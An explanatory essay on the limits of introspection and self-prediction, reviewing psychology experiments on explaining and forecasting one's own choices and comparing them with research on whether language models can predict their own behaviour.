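# Limits of introspection and self-prediction in people and in AI systems

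## What does it mean to predict your own actions?

A self-prediction is a statement about what the person or system making it will do. A student makes one when she tells an interviewer on Thursday that she will vote on Tuesday. An AI system makes one when it says whether it would refuse a certain request. Psychologists have compared people's predictions with their later behaviour for decades, and the predictions are wrong often enough to need explaining. One common explanation is that people cannot observe the mental processes that produce their behaviour. Researchers now make the same comparison for language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask whether these models can predict their own behaviour any better than people can.

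When the student says "I will vote", she may be estimating what she will do or announcing a decision. Her roommate could make the same sort of estimate, reasoning that the student voted last time and passes the polling station on her way to lectures, so she will probably go. The same words can express either an estimate or a decision. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which a worried candidate would mean as a forecast and a rebellious one as a plan. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by how the speaker would justify them. An estimate needs evidence that the thing will happen, whereas an intention needs a reason for doing it. For example, the council's wish to close the library is a good reason for the student to vote, but it is almost no evidence that she will get to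 the polling station.

Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's own list doesn't match, the fault may be in what he bought, and in that case "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). Similarly, a student who tells an interviewer she will vote on Tuesday and then stays at home may have lied, misjudged the evidence, or meant what she said and failed to do it. A researcher who only checks her answer against the electoral register scores all three as the same error.

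People sometimes answer a question about what they will do without really trying to predict it. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, And Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, found that many people who said they would not vote did vote. The possible reasons they list include wanting to end the interview and wanting to express disapproval of politics.

Philosophers disagree about whether intending to do something includes believing that one will do it. "I intend to go, but I might not" does sound odd, which suggests that it does. But a forgetful person can intend to mail the bills on the way to work and, knowing what he is like, not believe that he will. He is a better forecaster than someone who predicts from intention alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Grice held that a person infers what she will do from the condition of her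 will together with premises about her own abilities. This account fits the forgetful person well, because it treats an intention as one piece of evidence among several.

Explaining an action afterwards is also different from predicting it. If the interviewer rings back on Wednesday and asks the student why she voted, her answer is about what caused something she has already done. She could always predict correctly whether she will vote and still be wrong every time about why. Much of the evidence for poor introspection consists of bad explanations, while the evidence for poor foresight consists of bad predictions, so researchers have to show that the two failures are connected.

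### The argument from people to machines

The argument that would connect them, and then extend the result to AI, has four steps.

1. People cannot observe the processes that produce their behaviour.
2. Therefore they mispredict their behaviour.
3. An artificial agent's self-model, meaning the representation that it has of itself and can use to predict its own behaviour, is also incomplete.
4. Therefore an artificial agent will mispredict itself too.

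The claim about what people can observe is empirical, and how interesting it is depends on what counts as a process. For substrate-level processes, the physical or computational activity that produces a decision, the claim is true of everyone but uninteresting, since nobody feels her neurons fire. It is more interesting when applied to causes that a psychologist could name. For instance, the student might think she votes out of civic duty when she actually votes because her friends are going. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made their much-cited 1977 claim about causes of this kind. They did not extend it to people's own attitudes and current sensations, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), they thought people could know with "near certainty".

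The claim that people mispredict themselves is also empirical, and anyone can check it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. But it doesn't follow from people's lack of access to the processes behind their actions. That inference would need the premise that accurate prediction requires observing the processes that produce the outcome. The premise is false, since Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from long records without knowing what moves the moon. It may still be true that missing access makes errors larger or more frequent than they would otherwise be, but this is a causal hypothesis that logic alone can't establish.

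An artificial agent's self-model is incomplete partly for logical reasons. There are proofs that a system cannot compute certain things about itself, and they apply to every machine that meets their assumptions. How much a particular system's self-model leaves out, and whether the missing part matters to the question asked, has to be measured. An incomplete self-model can still predict accurately. For example, an alarm clock that displays 07:00 as the time of its next ring contains no description of its own circuits, but the display is right nearly every morning. The conclusion about artificial agents therefore has the same gap as the one about people, and it also relies on an analogy between brains and networks.

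### Where a self-prediction can come from

To give the interviewer an honest estimate, the student can draw on her present state of mind, how she imagines Tuesday going, her voting record, and what she knows about students and elections in general.

Introspection is learning about one's own states or processes from the inside, without inferring them from behaviour or general knowledge. *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) defines it more loosely, as the ability to access one's own mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets three minimum conditions: the process must yield judgments about mental matters, about one's own mind only, and about what is going on now or within a very narrow window around now. Because of the third condition, introspection alone cannot produce a prediction. In the encyclopedia's example, you cannot know by introspection alone that you will feel depressed if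 your candidate loses in November, though you may know your attitude to the election today. Through introspection you can learn that you are resolved or reluctant now, but to predict what you will do next Tuesday you also need a further belief, such as "when I feel this determined, I usually follow through".

In imagined rehearsal, the student instead pictures the end of her last lecture, the walk and the queue, and notes what she seems inclined to do. She does not need to see how her mind makes the decision, because she can give it an imagined situation and observe the result, much as one can find out what a calculator will show by pressing the keys. The method goes wrong when the imagined Tuesday lacks something in the real one, such as rain or an essay due at midnight.

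Using her record doesn't require an inner view either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, people might learn that they like Thai food by noticing that they drive across town to get it. In all three elections that Rogers and Aida studied, past turnout predicted future turnout better than people's own forecasts did. She can also use general knowledge about people like her, such as how often students vote in local elections. A prediction based on how similar agents, or the same agent, behaved in the past is called the outside view. Her roommate can take it as easily as she can.

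The question of whether the student has any advantage over the roommate is about privileged access. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the phrase as being in a better position than anyone else to acquire knowledge of one's own mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) distinguishes two claims within it, that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people sometimes reach it by a method only they can use. For comparing predictors, it is more useful to define privileged access strictly, as a source of knowledge about oneself that an equally informed and equally capable outsider lacks. This definition excludes any advantage that comes only from having observed more. Gilbert Ryle suggested that people know themselves better than others do only because they are always present to observe their own behaviour, and a roommate who had followed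 the student around for ten years would have that advantage too. An equally informed outsider could use the student's record and her general knowledge, but introspection, if it works, is available only to her. Rehearsal is privileged to the extent that nobody else can run the same decision process on the same imagined input.

Suppose that the student votes, as she said she would. Her correct prediction doesn't show which of the four sources she used, since any of them could have produced the same "yes". She may have been right without knowing anything about herself. If eight in ten students vote and every student predicts "yes", eight in ten predictions will be correct. Making the prediction may even have helped cause her to vote. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reported that telephoning students before an election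 to ask this question raised turnout, though the field study in J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* found no significant effect.

Research on AI faces the same difficulty. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that accuracy cannot settle which process produced a model's report about itself, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that researchers also need evidence about the mechanism. Without that evidence, researchers can still change what information the predictor has. For example, they could give the roommate everything the student knows about her own past and see whether the student still predicts her own actions better. If she does, she and the roommate are at least not using the same evidence in the same way.

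### Three ways to score a prediction

"People predict themselves badly" can mean several things, which an invented example helps to separate. Ten students each state the chance that they will vote, where a vote counts as 1 and an abstention as 0.

| Student | Stated chance | Outcome | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
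| E | 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| F | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |
| G | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| H | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| I | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |
| J | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

Bias is the average difference between predicted and actual behaviour, with its direction. The students' stated chances average 0.75 and half of them voted, so the bias is +0.25: as a group they overpredict voting by 25 percentage points. (The "unbiased" in Rogers and Aida's title refers to something else, the demographic make-up of the people who say they will vote.)

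Discrimination is how well predictions separate the cases where the behaviour occurs from those where it does not. Researchers usually measure it by correlation, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. Here, four of the five confident students voted but only one of the five doubtful ones did, which gives a respectable correlation of 0.6.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Students who gave themselves a 90% chance of voting were close to calibrated, since 80% of them voted, but only 20% of those who gave themselves a 60% chance did.

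Bias, calibration and discrimination can change independently. Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast removes the bias but leaves the correlation at exactly 0.6. Calibration is still imperfect, because the confident group now says 65% and votes at 80%, so its forecasts are too low. If all ten students had said 50%, they would have had no bias and perfect calibration, but their answers would have been useless for telling voters from non-voters. This distinction matters when explaining bad self-prediction. A cause that raises everyone's forecast by the same amount produces bias without affecting discrimination, so evidence of bias is weak evidence of poor discrimination.

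### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. The text the model receives is called its context, and it can include instructions, the conversation so far and documents. In one forward pass, the computer uses the weights to calculate from the context a probability for every possible next piece of text (a word or part of one). The intermediate numbers in this calculation, called activations, are the closest thing a model has to inner states. A program then draws one piece at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the context and starts the next pass. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of passes.

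Sampling limits how accurately a model can predict its own answers. If its probabilities for a question are 70% "yes" and 30% "no", the forecast "I will answer yes" is right 70% of the time at best, however well the model knows itself. The best forecast it can make is "yes, with 70% probability". Lowering a setting called temperature makes the more likely answer even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the same probabilities become about 84% and 16%, and near zero the model almost always answers "yes".

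Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. It can teach a model to predict itself, but it also makes it a slightly different model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found in *Strangers to Themselves* that training models on records of their own behaviour taught them some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour they were predicting.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that builds the context, calls tools such as a web browser, and loops until the task is done. An agent's fortieth step depends on what the tools returned during the previous thirty-nine, and the model's weights contain no information about those results.

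The student's four sources differ for a model. A model has no record of its past conversations unless training has encoded them in its weights or the harness includes them in its context, so it may have answered the same question many times without being able to consult any of those answers. It can easily rehearse by writing out an imagined answer before predicting the real one. Singh and colleagues note that a model might also simulate its own forward pass without writing anything, which would give it privileged access but would not count as introspection in their strong sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes modelling oneself well from being aware of one's own processing.

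*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access to inner states is possible on certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. Some apparent cases can be explained without it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that a model can sometimes state its own sampling temperature correctly after writing a sentence, but a different model does just as well when it reads the same prompt and sentence.

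A language model has a lot of general knowledge to draw on when it predicts its own actions. Its training text may well include a great deal about how AI assistants behave, and a fluent answer to "what would you do?" may draw on nothing else. When Blandfort and Pawar asked a model about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself, the answers predicted that model's behaviour just as well.

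## How much can people observe of the processes behind their choices?

Blandfort and Pawar compared a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI agents in general. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made a similar comparison in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, they compared the reasons people gave for their own judgments with the reasons outsiders expected them to have. The answers were so alike that Nisbett and Wilson thought both groups had reached them in the same way, by considering what would plausibly cause such a judgment. If that is right, a student explaining why she voted is making an inference that her roommate could also make.

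Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the content of their thoughts, such as their feelings, plans and focus of attention, but argued that they may lack access to the process, meaning the mental operations that turn a situation into a judgment or a choice. For example, most people can give their mother's maiden name but can't say how they came up with it. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson thought he could, because he had first remembered his uncle's surname, which was the same. But the uncle's surname is an intermediate result, and how he retrieved it is just as unclear.

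### Explanations that miss the cause

In most of the experiments in the 1977 paper, the researchers change one feature of a situation, measure whether it affects what people do, and then ask those people what influenced them.

In one of these experiments, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings arranged in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

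In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had picked to bring a particular answer to mind later. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

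Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without a cue, about half of the cued students who gave it would have done so anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the real reason. Nisbett and Wilson similarly conceded that their participants may often have been right to think something else mattered more.

An older experiment by Norman Maier, which they reviewed, is harder to explain away. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Once they had run out of ideas, he casually set one cord swinging as he walked about the room. They typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even under persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some people a weight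 twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So even the people who correctly named the swinging cord may have been guessing.

None of this shows how often people are wrong about themselves in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected participants to be wrong. They also admitted that they were bad at choosing these situations, since most of the features they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them.

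### The comparison with observers

To show where people's explanations come from, Nisbett and Wilson relied mainly on an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. The researchers could calculate a factor's true effect by comparing the average ratings with and without it.

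A separate group of observers, who never saw a file, answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive. The table gives the correlations across the five factors.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
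| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what influenced their ratings of intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. It is common knowledge that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. On the other ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the true effects, and the observers did about equally badly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying common theories about what causes what, which are correct for some judgments and wrong for others. They also proposed a stricter test of awareness, which is close to a test for privileged access. Under this test, a person's report should count only if it is more accurate than an observer's report based on a general description of the situation.

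People can use the same theories to predict their behavior as well as to explain it. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, and that participants denied that the others had influenced them. When Latané and Darley described the experiments to new people and asked how they would behave, they also said the presence of others would make no difference.

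### What the critics objected to

In their 1978 reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the 1977 paper never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. Without a definition, a defender of the thesis can reclassify an accurate report as a report of content. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they re-analysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them.

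It isn't surprising that a re-analysis could change the result, because each correlation in the table rests on only five points, one for each factor. With so few points, the conventional 95% interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to +0.90, which rules out very little. The points are also averages over many readers. Suppose the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, and both said so. Each would have been right about herself, but the averages would show no effect and no self-knowledge. And since each reader saw only one version of the file, she couldn't find out how she would have rated the applicant without the coffee.

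Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that the accuracy of verbal reports depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to at that moment. If someone asks them afterwards why they did something, they may need information that they never attended to, and they fill the gap by inference. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, took their dispute with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. The two sides disagree less than this suggests. A chess player who mutters "if I take the knight, I lose the bishop" is reporting intermediate results, which Nisbett and Wilson would have called content, and nothing she says explains why that move occurred to her first. Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had not tested people who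 were interrupted in the middle of a judgment or coached to watch for its causes, so they couldn't claim that accurate reports were impossible.

In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many supposed demonstrations of unconscious influence rest on weak tests of awareness. A test should ask about what drove the choice, and they doubted that position drove the choice of stockings. A shopper might examine the pairs from left to right and prefer the latest one unless it seems worse than the one before. If the stockings are identical, she will choose the rightmost pair. If she then says that she chose on quality and that position had nothing to do with it, she has described her reasoning correctly.

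This is a good reply to the claim that she doesn't know how she chose. But she still doesn't know that her way of comparing stockings favours whatever lies on the right, which she would need to know to predict her choice from a new row. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson himself conceded that the claims of 1977 had been too far-reaching, but he still held that much of the mind's work is unconscious.

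### Reasons for choices that people never made

Many papers cited the 1977 paper, but few researchers followed it up. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, remarked that no empirical research programme was continuing its work, and offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" to fill the gap. These experiments can show that a particular person's explanation is false, whereas the earlier ones could only compare groups.

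In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. The figure rose to at most 26% when counting what they said in a later interview. Participants were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces were very different than when they were similar, though people with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better than those with two or five seconds.

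Some of the reasons could not have been reasons for the original choice. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. Others clearly referred to the original face, as when a participant praised the woman's smile although the woman in the photograph he now held was not smiling. Most were too general to assign to either face. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations equally confident, detailed and emotional in both kinds of trial.

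The experiment shows that people can produce a convincing explanation without consulting any memory of the choice, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that they consulted one. Johansson and colleagues also mention a radical reading of this similarity, on which people may be making up their reasons even when nobody has swapped anything. The similarity doesn't establish that, because a witness who has mixed up two days can sound as confident as she does about a day she remembers correctly.

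Other researchers have found the effect too. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe it as replicated across a variety of domains. Detection rates differ a good deal between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), where the researchers altered people's ratings instead of swapping their choices, participants detected 40.5% of the changes.

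*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014) reports that adolescents spoke up about roughly 10% of the swaps when they happened, but that the detection rate afterwards was above 50%. They may have noticed many of the swaps and said nothing. Johansson had told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews with his own participants ruled this explanation out.

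Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested choice blindness in two computerised experiments. The first used colour photographs, and 41 participants each saw eight swaps. They mentioned 56% of these at the time. The researchers then told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs from a sheet. Participants correctly identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly mentioned. Ten participants had mentioned no swaps during the experiment, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Other participants had thought they had pressed the wrong key. Eight of the ten said they had explained the picture in front of them anyway, so they had knowingly made up their reasons.

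Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils were larger after a swap than after an ordinary trial, even when the participant did not mention the swap. This shows that the brain registered the mismatch, but not whether the person was aware of it. The memory test is better evidence of awareness, although someone who has just learned about the swaps may partly work out which pairs they affected.

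The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as the original had, and gave much weaker evidence that people noticed swaps without mentioning them. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the unmentioned swaps across both experiments, but most of these were swaps of colour photographs. They also acknowledge that people may have other reasons for staying silent when a live experimenter performs a card trick. The original figure of 13% therefore probably underestimates how often people notice the swap, but some people do seem to miss it, at least with unfamiliar faces.

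Even if every participant missed the swap, that would be only indirect evidence about introspection. A participant may have known exactly why she preferred a face when she chose it, then forgotten a few seconds later which of the two strangers she had chosen.

### The introspection illusion

Participants in these experiments rarely seem to have felt they were guessing. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that this is partly because people seldom get feedback on their explanations. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in his life. If he sleeps well during an especially stressful week, he can say the stress must have exhausted him.

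The psychologist Emily Pronin introduced the term "introspection illusion" for a related tendency. People treat their own introspection as a direct view of the causes of what they think and do, but they don't trust other people's introspection in the same way. They judge themselves by their thoughts and intentions, giving little weight to their behaviour, but they judge other people mainly by behaviour. Suppose the student and her roommate both vote the way their friends do. The student searches her thoughts, finds no wish to conform, and concludes that she decided for herself. She thinks her roommate was following the crowd, because she sees that her roommate voted the way her friends did.

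The student's lack of access to her roommate's thoughts may explain part of the difference, but not all of it. When researchers gave participants detailed reports of other people's introspections, the participants still treated those introspections as unreliable while trusting their own.

The illusion is giving introspection more weight than it deserves, so the size of the error depends on how much it deserves. If introspection were worthless, the student should ignore it and look only at her voting record. If it is fairly accurate about some things, she is right to rely on it for those, and her mistake is trusting it about everything else or dismissing her roommate's introspection. To find out how much weight introspection deserves, researchers need to measure how accurate individuals are about their own choices, which neither the observer comparison nor the card trick did.

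### Comparing stated weights with actual choices

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how much people could observe of how they chose between options with several attributes. In two of their studies people chose between homes to rent, and in a third between films, knowing that they would have to watch the trailer for one of the films they picked. Each person made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

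The standard model of such a choice gives every attribute a weight and adds up the results:

value of an option = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ is the option's score on the first attribute, from 0 to 1, and w₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute. A negative weight means she prefers less of it. She chooses the option with the higher total.

A simplified example with two attributes shows how a person's weights can be inferred from her choices. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Someone with a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen values A at 0.695 and B at 0.555, so she takes A. If her weights were reversed, she would value A at 0.255 and B at 0.775, and would take B. One choice gives little information about the weights, but a computer can search for the weights that best fit all hundred choices.

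Earlier studies had assumed that everyone chooses in this way. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of three common shortcuts: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters to the person, and considering which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. The full model, without shortcuts, best described only 40% of participants. A researcher who fitted it to everybody would have got some people's weights wrong and then blamed poor introspection for the mismatch with their reports.

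After choosing, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers then correlated each person's stated weights with her fitted weights across the nine attributes. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films.

Many of the high scores came from people who had used only one attribute, since they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. About half the participants in the home studies had chosen this way. When the researchers left them out, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less accurate about their method. Between 35% and 47% of them correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they had or had not used, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

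These figures surprised people in the field. The researchers described the home study to 147 decision scientists, including faculty members, postdocs and graduate students, and asked them to predict the results. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, with an average guess of 0.32. The same experts were almost exactly right about the shortcuts, predicting that 36% would report them all correctly. So the experts underestimated how well people know what they care about, but they weren't pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

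### Did the participants know more than an outsider?

Nisbett and Wilson would not have taken high accuracy alone as evidence of introspection. They had discussed older studies in which stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say with some accuracy how much weight they gave to different factors, and suggested that these experts were just repeating what they had learned in training. They asked researchers to check whether a person's reports about herself add anything to what general theories about such judgments would predict.

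Morris and colleagues ran a check of this kind, in a design that researchers have since adapted for language models. They showed each new participant all the choices one original participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they could state that person's weights and shortcuts. These observers had much better information than those of 1977, who had only a summary description, but they still did worse than the people they were observing. The average correlation between their stated weights and the fitted weights was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also more likely to report their shortcuts correctly, although they weren't paid for accuracy.

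An observer can therefore recover a good deal from the choices alone, but the person who made them knows more. That extra knowledge might come from introspection or from ordinary private information. For example, someone who has lived beside a motorway may remember hating it and infer that traffic must have mattered to her. The researchers looked for signs of such private information, but people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers who resembled their partner in characteristics such as age and background were no more accurate about the partner. Both results count against the private-information explanation but, as the researchers say, don't rule it out.

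A defender of the 1977 paper could also say that the weights are content. Perhaps a participant decided early on to look for somewhere quiet with a big kitchen, and later remembered that decision. Nisbett and Wilson explicitly allowed that knowing one's own intentions could give a person an advantage over an observer. This preserves the distinction between content and process but makes it much less interesting, because content would then include much of how people choose. It would also give people privileged access in the strict sense, since the observers saw every choice but not the intention.

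The participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Their scores on questionnaires about how reflective and insightful they were did not predict how accurately they reported their weights or shortcuts. This fits Pronin's point that feeling insightful is a poor guide to being right. Some of the variation in accuracy may be noise, since each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes.

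### What people have access to and what they lack

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers and Morris's home-hunters were answering different questions. The home-hunters reported on attributes listed in a table, which they knew were possible reasons for choosing a home. The shoppers, like the students who had memorised word pairs, were explaining the effect of something they had never considered as a reason. People can be good at one task and bad at the other. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the two homes but did not ask whether the order had influenced anyone, so a participant could have reported all nine weights perfectly without knowing that she tended to pick the home on the right.

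Real choices rarely come with the options' attributes listed in a table. Someone viewing a flat may respond to the afternoon light or the agent's manner without listing either as an attribute, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of influences that haven't been spelled out for them. They also expect more difficulty with choices about other people, where participants may prefer not to know, or not to admit, that a social bias played a part.

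Nobody can observe by introspection the neural events that weigh their options. In some theories of decision-making, the brain accumulates evidence for each option until one total reaches a threshold, but the theories differ over whether older evidence gradually fades. A participant choosing between homes may know that size mattered to her twice as much as the kitchen, but she can't tell by introspection whether the older evidence faded. She also doesn't notice the brain activity that precedes a decision in some experiments.

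A person may not need a description of her neurons to predict which of two new homes she will choose. If the weights she reports giving to a home's features are right and stay the same, they are enough to work out her choice, and the description would add little. But Morris's participants described choices they had already made. A person who knows how she weighed those features last week may still be wrong about how she will weigh them next week, when the rent is due or a friend is moving in nearby.

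## How accurately do people predict what they will do?

To test self-prediction, psychologists ask people what they will do and later check what they did. They often also ask someone else to predict the same behaviour. Without that comparison, a high error rate might only mean that the behaviour was hard for anyone to predict.

### Charity, cooperation and voting

People typically believe they are more generous than their peers, which can hardly be true of nearly everyone. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked whether people are too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves. Comparing people's predictions about themselves and about others with what people actually do can answer this.

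In one study, students said whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive for the American Cancer Society, and how many of their peers would. In another, participants said whether they would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game two players each choose to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each earns more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Epley and Dunning also asked students in a large psychology class whether they would vote in a coming US presidential election. Other students, who had a few relevant facts about each of them, made the peer predictions. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives these results:

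| Behaviour | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% |

(Dunning cites the same experiment for the voting figures and the game figures, so one of the two references is probably a slip.)

The students overpredicted their own good behaviour by 40, 23 and 29 percentage points, but their peers' by only 13, 3 and 6 points. So people seem to be roughly right about how well others will behave and much too generous about themselves. According to an article in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people also overestimate how likely they are to keep a romantic relationship going or to volunteer for an unpleasant experiment so that a ten-year-old girl won't have to.

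Part of the gap may come from how people answer yes-or-no questions. Suppose every student has a 61% chance of voting and knows it. If they must answer yes or no, they should all say yes, so the class will seem to predict 100% turnout even though nobody has misjudged anything. A student estimating turnout among her peers can answer 61%. This rounding could explain much of the gap for voting and cooperation, but it can't plausibly explain the gap for buying daffodils. If everyone who said yes had at least an even chance of buying one, at least 41.5% of the students would have bought one. The actual figure was 43%, so almost everyone who said yes would have had to have a chance only slightly above even.

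Dunning and Emily Balcetis later avoided the rounding problem by asking students for a probability. They showed the students an experiment in which a research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked how likely they would be to help pick them up. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether alone or in a group of three. They thought 72% of other students would help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers actually ran the experiment, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group.

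The students' predictions about other people were also too high, by 22 points for people alone and 27 points for people in groups. But the students knew that other people help less in a group, and were nearly right about how much less, while expecting no such effect on themselves. Dunning describes a similar result for a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their spending. People thought the service would make almost no difference to whether they kept to their own budget, but would make others 17% more likely to keep to theirs. It made people about 11% more likely to do so.

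The bias varies by culture. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008), in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, found that people from individualist cultures overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were generally more accurate. In one of their studies, children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would donate to other children, and a week later the researchers asked them to donate. Children from more individualist countries, such as Britain, gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries, such as Spain, gave as many on average as they had predicted. This average doesn't show that each child in the second group predicted accurately, because those who gave more than they had predicted could offset those who gave less.

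### Telling voters from non-voters

Bias and discrimination can vary independently, so a student who overestimates her chance of voting may still know more about it than her roommate does. In their second paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning argued that self-knowledge improves discrimination but worsens bias.

The voting figures support the claim about bias much better than the claim about discrimination. In one of the voting studies Dunning describes, students' predictions about themselves correlated 0.51 with whether they voted, while predictions by peers who had five pieces of information about the student's view of the election correlated 0.48. Even with 100 participants, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.51 would run from about 0.35 to 0.64. A difference of 0.03 is therefore too small to show that students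 predicted their own voting better than peers did, though it doesn't rule out a modest advantage.

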